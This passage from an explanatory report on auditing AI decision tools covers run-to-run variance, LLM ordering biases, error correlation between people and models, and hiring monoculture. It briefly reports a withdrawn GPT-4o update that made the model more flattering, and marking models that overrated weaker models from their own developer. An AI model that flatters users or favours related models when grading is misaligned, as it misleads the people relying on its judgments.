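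The figures also don't show what the remaining 90,000 consists of, because they describe how the tool's errors vary across claims, not across reruns of the same claim. Suppose half the claims are for burst pipes and half are for stolen bicycles, and the tool always reserves $1,000 too much for the pipes and $400 too much for the bicycles. The average error is $700 and the standard deviation is $300, as in the table. Every error would repeat on a rerun, and the insurer could remove them all by subtracting $1,000 from each burst-pipe reserve and $400 from each bicycle reserve.

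Alternatively, the tool's average answer to every claim might be exactly $700 too high, with all the variation occurring between runs of the same claim. The table would be identical, but separate corrections for pipes and bicycles would not help. Averaging nine runs of each claim would reduce the remaining error from 90,000 to 10,000. The insurer has to run the same claims several times to find out which remedy it needs.

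### Whether language models' errors repeat

Schneier and Sanders describe language models' mistakes as scattered. This could mean that the mistakes appear on unexpected cases, or that they disappear when somebody runs the same case again. Averaging several runs reduces only the second kind of mistake.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error comes from inconsistency between runs. They ran most questions at least 30 times and split the error into squared bias and variance (the square of the noise). They defined error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if a model's errors are all consistent and 1 if they are all inconsistent.

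The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Qwen3 model. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about how a model would behave in situations such as being disconnected.

Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. These questions were also harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were less consistent but about equally accurate. The same was true of runs in which a model took more steps to repair a piece of software.

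Hägele and colleagues also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so the average of ten answers had about a tenth of the variance of a single answer, but the bias did not change. They point out that averaging is impractical for an AI system that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo its first attempt. A decision-support tool doesn't have this problem, since it can run a case many times before anyone acts.

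For a choice between two options, the organisation can take a majority vote across runs instead of an average. If the tool is right on 60% of runs for a given case, the majority of 11 runs will be right about 75% of the time. But if it is right on only 40% of runs, the majority will be right about 25% of the time. Voting therefore makes the tool worse on the cases it usually gets wrong.

The result on model size is disputed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues concluded that larger, more capable models are often more incoherent.

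Graham and colleagues reply that the measure is misleading. When each answer is a single letter, the score for one question is very close to the number of runs that differ from the model's most common answer divided by the number of runs that are wrong. If a model is right eight times in nine, one run differs from the most common answer and one run is wrong, so it scores 1.000, the maximum. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine, one run differs and eight are wrong, so it scores 0.125. A model that spreads its nine answers evenly over three options scores 0.940, slightly less than the model that is right eight times in nine.

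Scoring a model by the share of its wrong answers that differ from its usual answer can make a better model look less consistent. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time on four questions, is wrong three times in ten on each of two others, and is always right on the rest. Six of its 46 wrong answers differ from its usual answer, so it scores about 0.13. A larger model is always right on eight of the questions and wrong twice in ten on each of the other two. All four of its wrong answers differ from its usual answer, so it scores 1, even though it departs from its usual answers less often than the small model does (four times in 100 rather than six).

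Graham and colleagues measured the consistency of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 model families in four other ways, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest on all four measures. The same was true of the science questions.

Their objection defeats the claim that larger models are less consistent, at least for these models and questions. But error-incoherence is still useful for deciding whether to average a model's repeated answers. If a model is right eight times in nine, taking its most common answer would remove all its error on that question. The score of 1.000 correctly describes this, but it does not mean that the model is erratic.

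The finding about longer reasoning also holds up better than the one about size, the only one Graham and colleagues re-measured. The flaw they identified lowers the score when a model is consistently wrong, so it should have lowered scores on the hard questions that take longer reasoning, but those scores rose. The flaw is also unlikely to explain the difference in scores between longer and shorter runs on the same question, because the two groups were about equally accurate.

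In Graham and colleagues' test of 175 questions, the 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely contradicted themselves. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. However, the researchers chose questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Models may contradict themselves more on a borderline insurance claim, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

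It would be sensible for companies to repeat the audit after training a model further on their own data, because the extra training may make it less consistent. Graham and colleagues found that versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on a narrow subject contradicted themselves more than the original did. Some of that training was deliberately harmful, such as examples of insecure code, but politically slanted answers to economics questions had a similar, smaller effect. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored the economics models' consistency. The researchers ran only a few such trials, and a company's data may have no such slant.

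These tests all used tasks for which Hägele and colleagues believed the models had the right objective. They worry that bias would account for most of the error where the objective is badly specified. The hospital tool that predicted costs instead of health needs had such an objective, so averaging many runs of it would not have helped patients.

### Ordering stock

We can compare models' errors with people's on the newsvendor problem, a business task in which a seller has to decide how much to stock before knowing the demand, and cannot reorder. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, gave it to 34 MBA students. The students ordered imaginary "wodgets", which cost 3 francs each in some rounds and 9 in others. Wodgets sold for 12 francs each and were worthless if unsold. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1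 to 300.

The seller can find the best order by working out whether one more wodget is worth buying at 3 francs. If it sells, he gains 9 francs, and if it doesn't, he loses 3. Buying it is worthwhile if the chance of selling it is above 25%, because 25% of 9 francs equals 75% of 3 francs. The chance that demand will reach 226 is exactly 25%, so he should stop at 225. As with the shop's sandwiches, the best order meets demand with a probability of (price − cost) / price. If a wodget costs 9 francs, that probability is 3/12, or 25%, so the best order is 75.

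In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave the same problem to three language models. Each model played 15 rounds and learned the actual demand and its profit after each one. The researchers repeated this ten times with different demand figures. The table compares the models' average orders with the students' and gives the expected profit, in francs, of placing each average order every time.

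| | Order at cost 3 | Profit | Order at cost 9 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 1,017 | 75 | 114 |
| MBA students | 177 | 970 | 134 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 979 | 175 | −84 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 968 | 169 | −61 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 897 | 158 | −22 |

The students ordered too few of the cheap wodgets and too many of the expensive ones. Schweitzer and Cachon suggest that they may have started from the average demand of about 150 and adjusted too little, or wanted to avoid the regret of a large mismatch between their order and the demand. Both explanations fit the results, whereas dislike of risk would have led the students to order too few of both wodgets. Feedback and training did not eliminate these errors.

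*Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, from UT Dallas, reports that university students showed the same pattern in a later replication at Cornell and UT Dallas. But experienced buyers may do better. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from Culverhouse College of Business, describes a newer paper whose title states that experience minimises the effect. A company should therefore compare a tool with its own buyers rather than with these students.

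The models' orders hardly depended on the cost. GPT-4 ordered about 180 wodgets whether they cost 3 francs or 9, while the students ordered fewer at the higher cost. At 9 francs, orders above about 150 lose money on average, so all three models' average orders would have made a loss, while the students' would have made a small profit. At 3 francs, GPT-4 did slightly better than the students. The models that recommended the same strategy to almost every company also made too little use of the facts they were given.

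Liu and colleagues describe a "paradox of intelligence", in which the more sophisticated GPT-4 behaved less rationally than GPT-4o. The table gives little support for this, because both models' orders were far from the best ones. GPT-4o's orders were nearly perfect only in another experiment, in which demand ranged from 901 to 1,200 and the prompt included the formula for the best order. Its average orders were then within about 0.1% of the best ones, while GPT-4's were within 1.4% and LLaMA-8B's were up to 11% too low. GPT-4 sometimes calculated the best order correctly and then moved away from it to "manage risk". A company that knows the formula can avoid this by calculating the order in a spreadsheet.

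The models also overreacted to the latest demand figure, which does not help predict the next one in this game. After the rounds in which their orders missed demand by the most, the models moved their next order towards the latest demand figure 69% to 100% of the time. The students did so 17% to 38% of the time, and usually left their order unchanged. This produces noise, because a model's recommendation depends on the previous day's demand. Starting a new conversation for each order should help, if the prompt includes the long-run demand figures.

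Some newer models do better. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and found that only some, such as GPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model, overcame the bias on the newsvendor problem. Those models still did poorly in a game covering a whole supply chain, where small changes in customer demand can grow into large swings in orders to suppliers. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) offers a possible reason from a similar simulation, in which the models, like people, gave too little weight to stock already on its way and so tended to order too much.

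*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that, on average, models came closer than people to the best answer in two experiments on ordering and forecasting. In the forecasting experiment, people changed their forecasts by 59% of their last error when demand was stable, although the best response was to leave them unchanged. When demand was unstable, people changed their forecasts by 89% of the error, close to the best response of 94%. All the models adjusted their forecasts less than people did, which is better when demand is stable but takes the forecast further from the best one when demand is unstable.

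Chen Zhi, one of Liu's co-authors, says in CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* that biases persist in newer models, though often for different reasons, but the article gives no figures or model names. The newsvendor results from both Liu's and Zhao's teams come from models released by 2025, so a company should test the model it uses. It could ask the model for an order quantity at two very different costs, with everything else the same, and check whether the recommendation changes by the right amount.

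### A model that avoids most human biases

Some recent evidence suggests that AI models do not simply copy human biases. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested TypeSafe AI's Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text. They collected 41,500 responses from version 1.13.0 between 30 September and 5 October 2026.

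Jev avoided several well-known mistakes. It was right every time on nine puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and it never put money into a poor project just because somebody had already spent money on it. People often become more willing to gamble when a problem describes outcomes as losses instead of gains. In the original experiment, the share of people who chose the safe option fell from 72% to 22% with this change in wording, while Jev's share of safe choices fell from 100% to 97%.

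Irrelevant numbers affected Jev, but less than they affect people. The researchers asked it to recommend a sentence for shoplifting after telling it the total of two dice. It recommended sentences that were on average 0.3 months longer when the dice totalled nine than when they totalled three. In an earlier experiment with legal professionals, the difference was about 2.5 months. Jev also recommended nearly the same price for a car whatever the buyer's ethnicity or gender. The average prices for six groups of buyers differed by at most about $20, on a price of about $29,500.

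However, Jev failed on an adapted version of a classic probability question. The researchers asked whether it was more probable that a person had a certain job, or that the person had that job and also belonged to an activist group. The first must be at least as probable, since everyone who fits the second description also fits the first. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the classic version and wrong in all 500 responses to the adapted one. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was about 95%.

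To see whether this was a fluke, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more questions of the same kind and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of the responses. It was always right on eleven questions and always wrong on nine.

This supports part of what Schneier and Sanders argued, because it would have been hard to guess which questions Jev would get wrong, and Jev was confident in its wrong answers. But many of the mistakes were the same in every run, so averaging 500 runs would not have helped with those nine questions. A company that only reviewed Jev's low-confidence answers would also have missed the wrong answers to the adapted question.

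The order of the options sometimes had a large effect on Jev's answers. In one task, Jev chose between a programme that eliminated one risk completely and a programme that prevented more harm overall. It chose the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when the researchers listed that programme second, but in only 65.6% when they listed it first. On two of the 30 probability questions, reversing the options changed Jev's accuracy from 0% to 100%. An organisation can easily catch errors caused by option order by running each case in both orders and sending it to a person if the answers differ. This check would not catch questions that Jev gets wrong in both orders.

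An audit should also record the tool's probabilities, even if the chosen answer stays the same. In the classic version of the gambling problem, describing outcomes as losses raised the probability that Jev gave to the risky option by about 34 percentage points, though its choice hardly changed. Suppose a company's software approves a claim automatically when the probability is 80% or more and otherwise sends it to a handler. An irrelevant detail that lowered the probability from 83% to 77% would send the claim to a handler instead of approving it.

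### Repeating the audit after an update

An update can change a tool's errors on every case at once, whereas a team of people usually changes more gradually. For example, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew made the model more flattering without changing the model's name. The organisation should therefore keep a set of test cases with reference answers and run each new version on them before staff start using it.

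An organisation needs to know how much the tool's results vary without an update, so it should run the whole set of test cases at least twice on the old version. It can then compare the bias and the variation between runs before and after the update, and count the cases on which the tool's usual answer has changed. A tool that gets 20 of 200 cases wrong both before and after an update may be getting a different 20 wrong, and staff who have learned where to distrust it would then check the wrong cases.

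Corrections need checking too. Suppose an update reduces the bias of the insurer's tool from +$700 to +$100 and leaves the standard deviation at $300. If the insurer keeps subtracting $700 from the tool's estimates, its reserves will be too low by an average of $600 per claim, or $6 million over 10,000 claims. The mean squared error will be 450,000, compared with 100,000 if the insurer stopped correcting the estimates.

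The organisation should include some new test cases each time it tests a new version, since the supplier may have trained that version on cases that earlier customers sent in. It should also keep the old cases, because only they allow a direct comparison between versions.

Suppliers sometimes let customers keep using a dated version of a model, which gives the organisation time to finish the audit before switching. Running a small set of cases every month is still worthwhile, since the supplier may change other parts of the service. Imperatrice and colleagues tested a single version of Jev within a week and still could not rule out that the service had changed between their runs.

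## Checking whether errors fall on the same cases

An organisation can't tell from error rates alone whether its staff and its tool can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose a claims handler and a tool each misjudge 10% of claims when deciding whether to pay or refuse. Comparing their answers will reveal only the mistakes they don't share, so the usefulness of the comparison depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

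### The chance that both are wrong

Call the two error rates p and q. Score each decider 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that their average scores are p and q. The two scores multiply to 1 only when both deciders are wrong, so the average of that product is the probability that both are wrong. Subtracting pq, the probability we would expect by chance, gives the covariance of the scores. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)), gives the error correlation, r. Rearranged, this becomes:

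P(both wrong) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

At r = 0, the deciders are wrong together only as often as they would be by chance, and at r = 1 they are always wrong on the same cases. The table shows results for values of r in between, when both error rates are 10% and there are only two possible answers.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Handler's errors that the tool gets right | Cases on which they disagree | Errors among cases on which they agree |
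|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% | 7.2% | 6.9% |

If the handler's and the tool's errors have a correlation of 0.6, the answers they agree on are wrong 6.9% of the time, not much better than the 10% for either alone. They also disagree less often than a pair with independent errors would. A manager who treats frequent agreement as a good sign will therefore prefer the correlated pair, even though it catches fewer mistakes.

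### Why errors coincide

Two decision-makers can make errors on the same cases without thinking alike, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of an insurer's claims are hard, and the handler and the tool each get 42% of the hard claims and 2% of the easy ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 10% each. Even if their errors are independent within each group of claims, both will be wrong on about 3.6% of all claims, giving their errors a correlation of 0.28.

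*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment on 27 independently developed versions of the same program. The experimenters ran each version on a million tests, and the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have by chance. The paper also cites breast-screening research which found that the lesions radiologists find difficult are difficult for AI too.

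Deciders may also share errors because of how they learned. For example, a language model trained on medical textbooks may pick up the same rules of thumb that mislead doctors. A mistake in the reference answers can also look like a shared error, because if two deciders both give the right answer, both will be marked wrong.

One decider may also copy the other. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial of diagnosis with an AI model. The model's list included every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the doctor, compared with 3% when it answered first. To measure error correlation, an organisation should therefore collect both answers before either decider sees the other's.

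### Counting shared errors on the organisation's own cases

To measure the overlap, the organisation needs to sort its test cases into four groups. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example for a hospital with 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong on 95 cases and the model on 75. Both are wrong on 15 cases, which is 2.1 times the roughly seven expected by chance if their errors were independent. Amoei and colleagues conclude that the hospital cannot assume the errors are independent. They suggest that it might refuse a tool if the number of shared errors is more than 1.2 times the number expected by chance.

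That limit seems too strict. The correlation in the example is only about 0.10, and the model is right on 80 of the clinician's 95 errors, or 84%. An independent model with the same accuracy would have been right on 88. The test is also hard to pass, since it requires the whole margin of error to fall below the limit. By the paper's calculation, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

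The hospital could instead measure how often the model is right when the clinician is wrong. The model is right in 84% of the clinician's 95 errors, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough for many decisions. The hospital should also look at the 60 cases that only the model gets wrong, since someone has to recognise that the clinician was right. Amoei and colleagues sensibly recommend a separate, lower limit on shared errors in cases where a mistake could cause serious harm.

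A more accurate model can be a worse check on a clinician's decisions, and a hospital that looks only at accuracy would miss this. Suppose an update reduces the hospital model's errors from 75 to 50, but 30 of the 50 are on cases that the clinician also gets wrong. The updated model is then right on only 65 of the clinician's 95 errors, down from 80.

### Error consistency

Researchers often report error consistency, the measure that Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead of the correlation. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, to whether each answer is right or wrong:

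κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The observed overlap is the share of cases on which the deciders are either both right or both wrong. The expected overlap is the share for independent deciders with the same error rates, p and q, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). In the second row of the first table, the observed overlap is 85.6% and the expected overlap is 82%. Kappa is therefore (85.6 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.2, the same as the correlation.

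Kappa equals r whenever both error rates equal p. In that case, the top of the fraction simplifies to 2 × (P(both wrong) − p²) and the bottom to 2p(1 − p). The twos cancel, leaving the covariance of the error scores divided by their variance, which is r. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa in terms of copying. At equal accuracy, a kappa of 0.2 is what we would see if one decider copied the other on a fifth of the cases and worked independently on the rest.

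Unequal error rates make both measures harder to interpret. If a tool is wrong on 5% of claims and a handler on 20%, they can both be wrong on at most 5%, so the correlation between their errors can't exceed 0.46 even if the handler misses every claim that the tool misses. If one decider makes no errors, kappa is zero no matter how many the other makes.

Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of deciders with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that, even with 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 cases per decider, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%, because accurate deciders make too few errors to compare. An insurer whose staff and tool each get 90% of claims right is at the edge of that range. In a test of 200 claims, it should expect two shared errors if the staff's and tool's errors are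 independent and five or six if their correlation is 0.2, a difference that chance could easily hide.

The insurer could collect more errors by testing hard claims, but the correlation among those may differ from the correlation among all claims. In the earlier example, it was zero among the hard claims and 0.28 overall. The insurer would need to test some easy claims too, and weight the results by how common each kind is in its ordinary work.

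### People and image-recognition software

Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with image-recognition networks. The images showed the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and people saw each one for a fifth of a second. Kappa averaged 0.33 between two people, but was only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain. On this evidence, the second network would have been a poor check on ResNet-50, and a person would have been a much better one.

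These images may exaggerate the difference, because they separate deciders who rely on shape from those who rely on texture. The networks and the people also differed in accuracy, which limits how high kappa can go. But Klein and colleagues reanalysed a larger 2021 study with 52 networks and a wider range of distorted images, and confirmed that people's errors were more like other people's than like the networks'. The data were too imprecise to determine which networks were most like people.

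Newer models make more human-like mistakes, at least on some images. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes of objects that ten people had also tried to identify. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were about as consistent with people in their errors as people were with one another. The other 30 were less consistent, with a median of 78% of the human level.

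Silhouettes may be a favourable case for the models. Geirhos and colleagues had already found that more accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or the mixed images. Eighty images are also far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend. Even so, an organisation should not assume that a current model's errors differ from people's as much as the 2020 networks' errors did.

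### Checking one language model with another

ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports on a 2026 survey by GWI, a market-research company. In the survey, 36% of UK business leaders said they cross-checked AI output with a different AI tool, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. The article does not report whether the leaders who cross-checked made fewer such decisions.

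Checking one model's answer against another's works only if the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. When a question has more than two possible answers, two wrong models may still disagree, which warns the user that at least one of them is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

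In one collection, of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have matched a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other collection, of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. These percentages don't measure how often both models were wrong, which an organisation would also need to know.

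Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee different mistakes. Models from the same company agreed on their errors more than models from different companies did, but only by 2 percentage points in the smaller collection and 7 in the larger one, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. A Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

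The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues suggest that models are converging as they improve. Alternatively, accurate models may get the straightforward questions right, so most of their remaining errors are on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem, noting that their measure treats all wrong answers alike even if some are closer to the right one.

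They also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. The models' errors were strongly correlated here too, at about 0.65 on average. However, any oddity in a human rating counts as an error for every model. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' own, the measured errors of two independent models would have a correlation of 0.5. Some of the 0.65 may therefore come from noise in the human ratings.

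Shared errors also matter when a company uses one model to mark another's work. If the marking model makes the same error, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the marking models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

### How many opinions 32 models provide

Adding more models to a panel helps less and less if their errors are correlated. Suppose n judges are equally noisy and every pair has an error correlation of r. Their average is then only as precise as the average of this many independent judges:

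Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.48, the effective number of independent judges is 2.0. A thousand judges would raise it only to 2.1, because it cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 language models three tasks of 1,000 items each. For every item, they already had judgements from 100 people. In two of the tasks, judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When Li and colleagues counted the models' answers only as right or wrong, the 32 models together were worth about two independent votes on every task.

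Li and colleagues compared the models with people by looking at how the 100 people had divided on each item. If 60 people chose one answer, 30 another and 10 the third, a good panel's votes would split in roughly the same proportions. On the three tasks, the 32 models matched the human split about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people picked at random would have. They estimated that even an unlimited number of similar models would have done no better than about four people. In a separate test on whether online comments were toxic, 32 models did only as well as 1.5 people.

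This comparison favours people, because the 100 people's answers define what is correct. If most of them shared a prejudice, it would count as the right answer, and a model without it would be marked wrong. The result shows that 32 models are a poor substitute for a survey of opinion, but not that three people would judge insurance claims as well as 32 models.

Li and colleagues improved panels of the five or seven most accurate models by replacing one or two of them with less accurate models whose errors were more varied. The new panels' majority votes were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and the panels were equivalent to 25% to 56% more people on a measure of how varied their errors were. The models they removed were among the six most accurate but largely duplicated one another. An organisation that picks a panel this way should test it on new cases, because some of the thousands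 of possible panels will look good by luck.

### Doctors and language models

A study of a professional task, medical diagnosis, tests more directly whether a person or a second model is the better check. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written patient descriptions from an online platform for doctors. Qualified physicians had submitted more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to list the five most likely diagnoses for each patient.

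The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed, compared with 51% of all cases. When they listed the correct diagnosis in a case that a model missed, they most often put it first. These percentages imply an error correlation of roughly 0.3 between a physician and a model.

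According to Amoei and colleagues, the study also found that the models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. This supports using a physician rather than a second model to check a model's diagnosis. It does not show whether a physician should ask a colleague or a model for a second opinion, because that depends on how similar physicians' errors are to one another. Zöller and colleagues found that adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's diagnoses more than adding another physician did, but those models were also more accurate than the average physician, which may explain some of the improvement.

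The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 40 cases, along with a group of senior physicians and a group of physicians with less experience. A group counted as right on a case if more than half its members were right.

| Who was right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both groups and the model | 16 |
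| Senior physicians and the model | 7 |
| Only the model | 13 |
| Nobody | 4 |

The correlation between the two groups' errors is 0.70, and the correlation between the senior physicians' errors and the model's is 0.39. The second figure is the highest possible with such different error rates, since the senior physicians made 17 errors and the model made only four. The senior physicians were wrong in all four cases the model got wrong, so the lower correlation does not show that they and the model would be a reasonable check on each other. The model was right in the other 13 cases the senior physicians got wrong.

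A hospital has to measure how well the model catches physicians' errors separately from how well physicians catch the model's, because a single correlation can't distinguish the two. Four errors are too few to conclude that physicians can no longer catch a modern model's mistakes. Even if physicians normally caught a third of them, they would have about a 20% chance of catching none of the four. The model may also have an advantage on rare diseases, because it was trained on text about all of them, while a physician has seen only a few.

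Similar evidence from business is scarce, and a hospital cannot simply use these figures. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count of how many errors unaided clinicians and a fixed language model share, and how many only one of them makes, on a hospital's own cases.

### One model at many companies

Errors also coincide across organisations when many of them use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that firms sharing a hiring algorithm can end up with worse recruits overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters and using it is each firm's best choice.

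An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each want to hire one of the same three applicants, who would be worth £25,000, £15,000 and £10,000 a year to either firm. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's recruiter usually ranks the three correctly, but 20% of the time she overlooks the best applicant's strengths and ranks him last. The two recruiters make this mistake independently. A tool makes the same mistake only 8% of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

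| | Average value of Firm A's recruit | Average value of Firm B's recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | £19,700 | £19,700 |
| Only Firm A uses the tool | £20,480 | £19,280 |
| Both use the tool | £19,400 | £19,400 |
| Each uses a different, independent tool | £19,950 | £19,950 |

Each firm gets a better recruit by using the tool, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, both do worse than they did with their recruiters. The best applicant goes unhired only if both firms overlook him. This happens 4% of the time with two independent recruiters who each overlook him 20% of the time, and 8% of the time with the shared tool. A shared tool would be better for both firms if it overlooked him less than 4% of the time.

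The last row assumes a second tool that is just as accurate but makes its mistakes independently. Either firm would gain by switching to it, so a firm has a selfish reason to avoid its competitors' tool. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, since different language models share many of their errors.

The harm to firms may also be modest. In the example, they lose 1.5% by sharing the tool. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models of the market.

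Kim and colleagues used their models' ratings of real CVs to simulate hiring. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms made the worst hires when they all shared one model. They made the best hires when each used one of the latest models from five companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but accuracy mattered more than variety in this simulation.

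Applicants can be affected more than firms. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. Even when every firm used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would have been 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random, although part of this gap may reflect applicants who suited none of the jobs. When all firms used the same model, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to be hired, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Applicants who did get offers benefited, because they tended to get several and could pick the firm they preferred.

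In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) examined which job applicants get rejected everywhere. They showed ten models from different companies a vacancy and two applicants, and asked which applicant to interview. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%.

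Much of this increase may benefit employers, because after post-training the models gave more weight to applicants' qualifications and so agreed more often about who was weaker. But eight of the ten models also became less likely to choose older applicants. After post-training, 20.1% of older applicants were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Their profiles were otherwise identical, so better judgment of qualifications cannot explain this gap.

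The exclusion rates would probably be lower in a real job market, because in the experiment all ten models compared each applicant with the same rival. The experiment also used fairly small models that anyone can download, and gave them summaries of applicants rather than full CVs.

Human employers share prejudices too. Bone and colleagues cite a large experiment from 2022 in which American employers were, on average, slightly less likely to call back Black applicants than White applicants with comparable applications. But employers varied widely, so an applicant rejected by one firm because of his race could still find others that treated him fairly. If those firms all adopted models with the same bias against older applicants, a 55-year-old would have fewer firms that would treat him fairly. No single firm could tell from its own records that the other firms' models shared this bias, so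 Bone and colleagues want regulators to run the same bias tests on many firms' tools and compare the results.

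## Weighing errors by cost and by time to detection

The recruiter and the screening tool in the first section made ten mistakes each. The tool turned away ten good candidates, while the recruiter turned away five good candidates and let five bad ones through. To choose between them, the employer has to work out what each kind of mistake costs.

### Pricing each kind of error

Suppose turning away a good candidate costs the employer £2,000, because it must search a little longer, and hiring a bad one costs £15,000 in wages, training and a second search. The tool's ten mistakes then cost £20,000 and the recruiter's cost £85,000. In a trade where good candidates are scarce, turning one away might cost £20,000. The tool's mistakes would then cost £200,000 and the recruiter's £175,000. With these error counts, the tool's mistakes cost less whenever rejecting a good candidate costs less than hiring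 a bad one, so the employer can choose by working out which mistake costs more, even without exact figures.

The cost of an error is the difference in value between the chosen option and the best one. In the earlier loan example, refusing the safer applicant therefore costs the bank more (£450) than lending to the riskier one (£320), although the refusal never appears in its accounts as a loss.

The cost assigned to an error should also include harm to other people that the organisation wants, or has a legal duty, to avoid. For example, an insurer that counted only its own money would record every wrongly refused claim as a saving.

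### Small regular losses and rare large ones

Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims a year and can choose between two tools. Tool A often recommends paying slightly too much. Tool B almost never makes a mistake, but when it does, it recommends paying a very large claim that the policy does not cover.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | £50 | £500,000 |
| Frequency | 1 claim in 4 | 1 claim in 50,000 |
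| Average loss per year | £125,000 | £100,000 |
| Chance of a year without any loss | 0% | 82% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | £129,000 | £690,000 |

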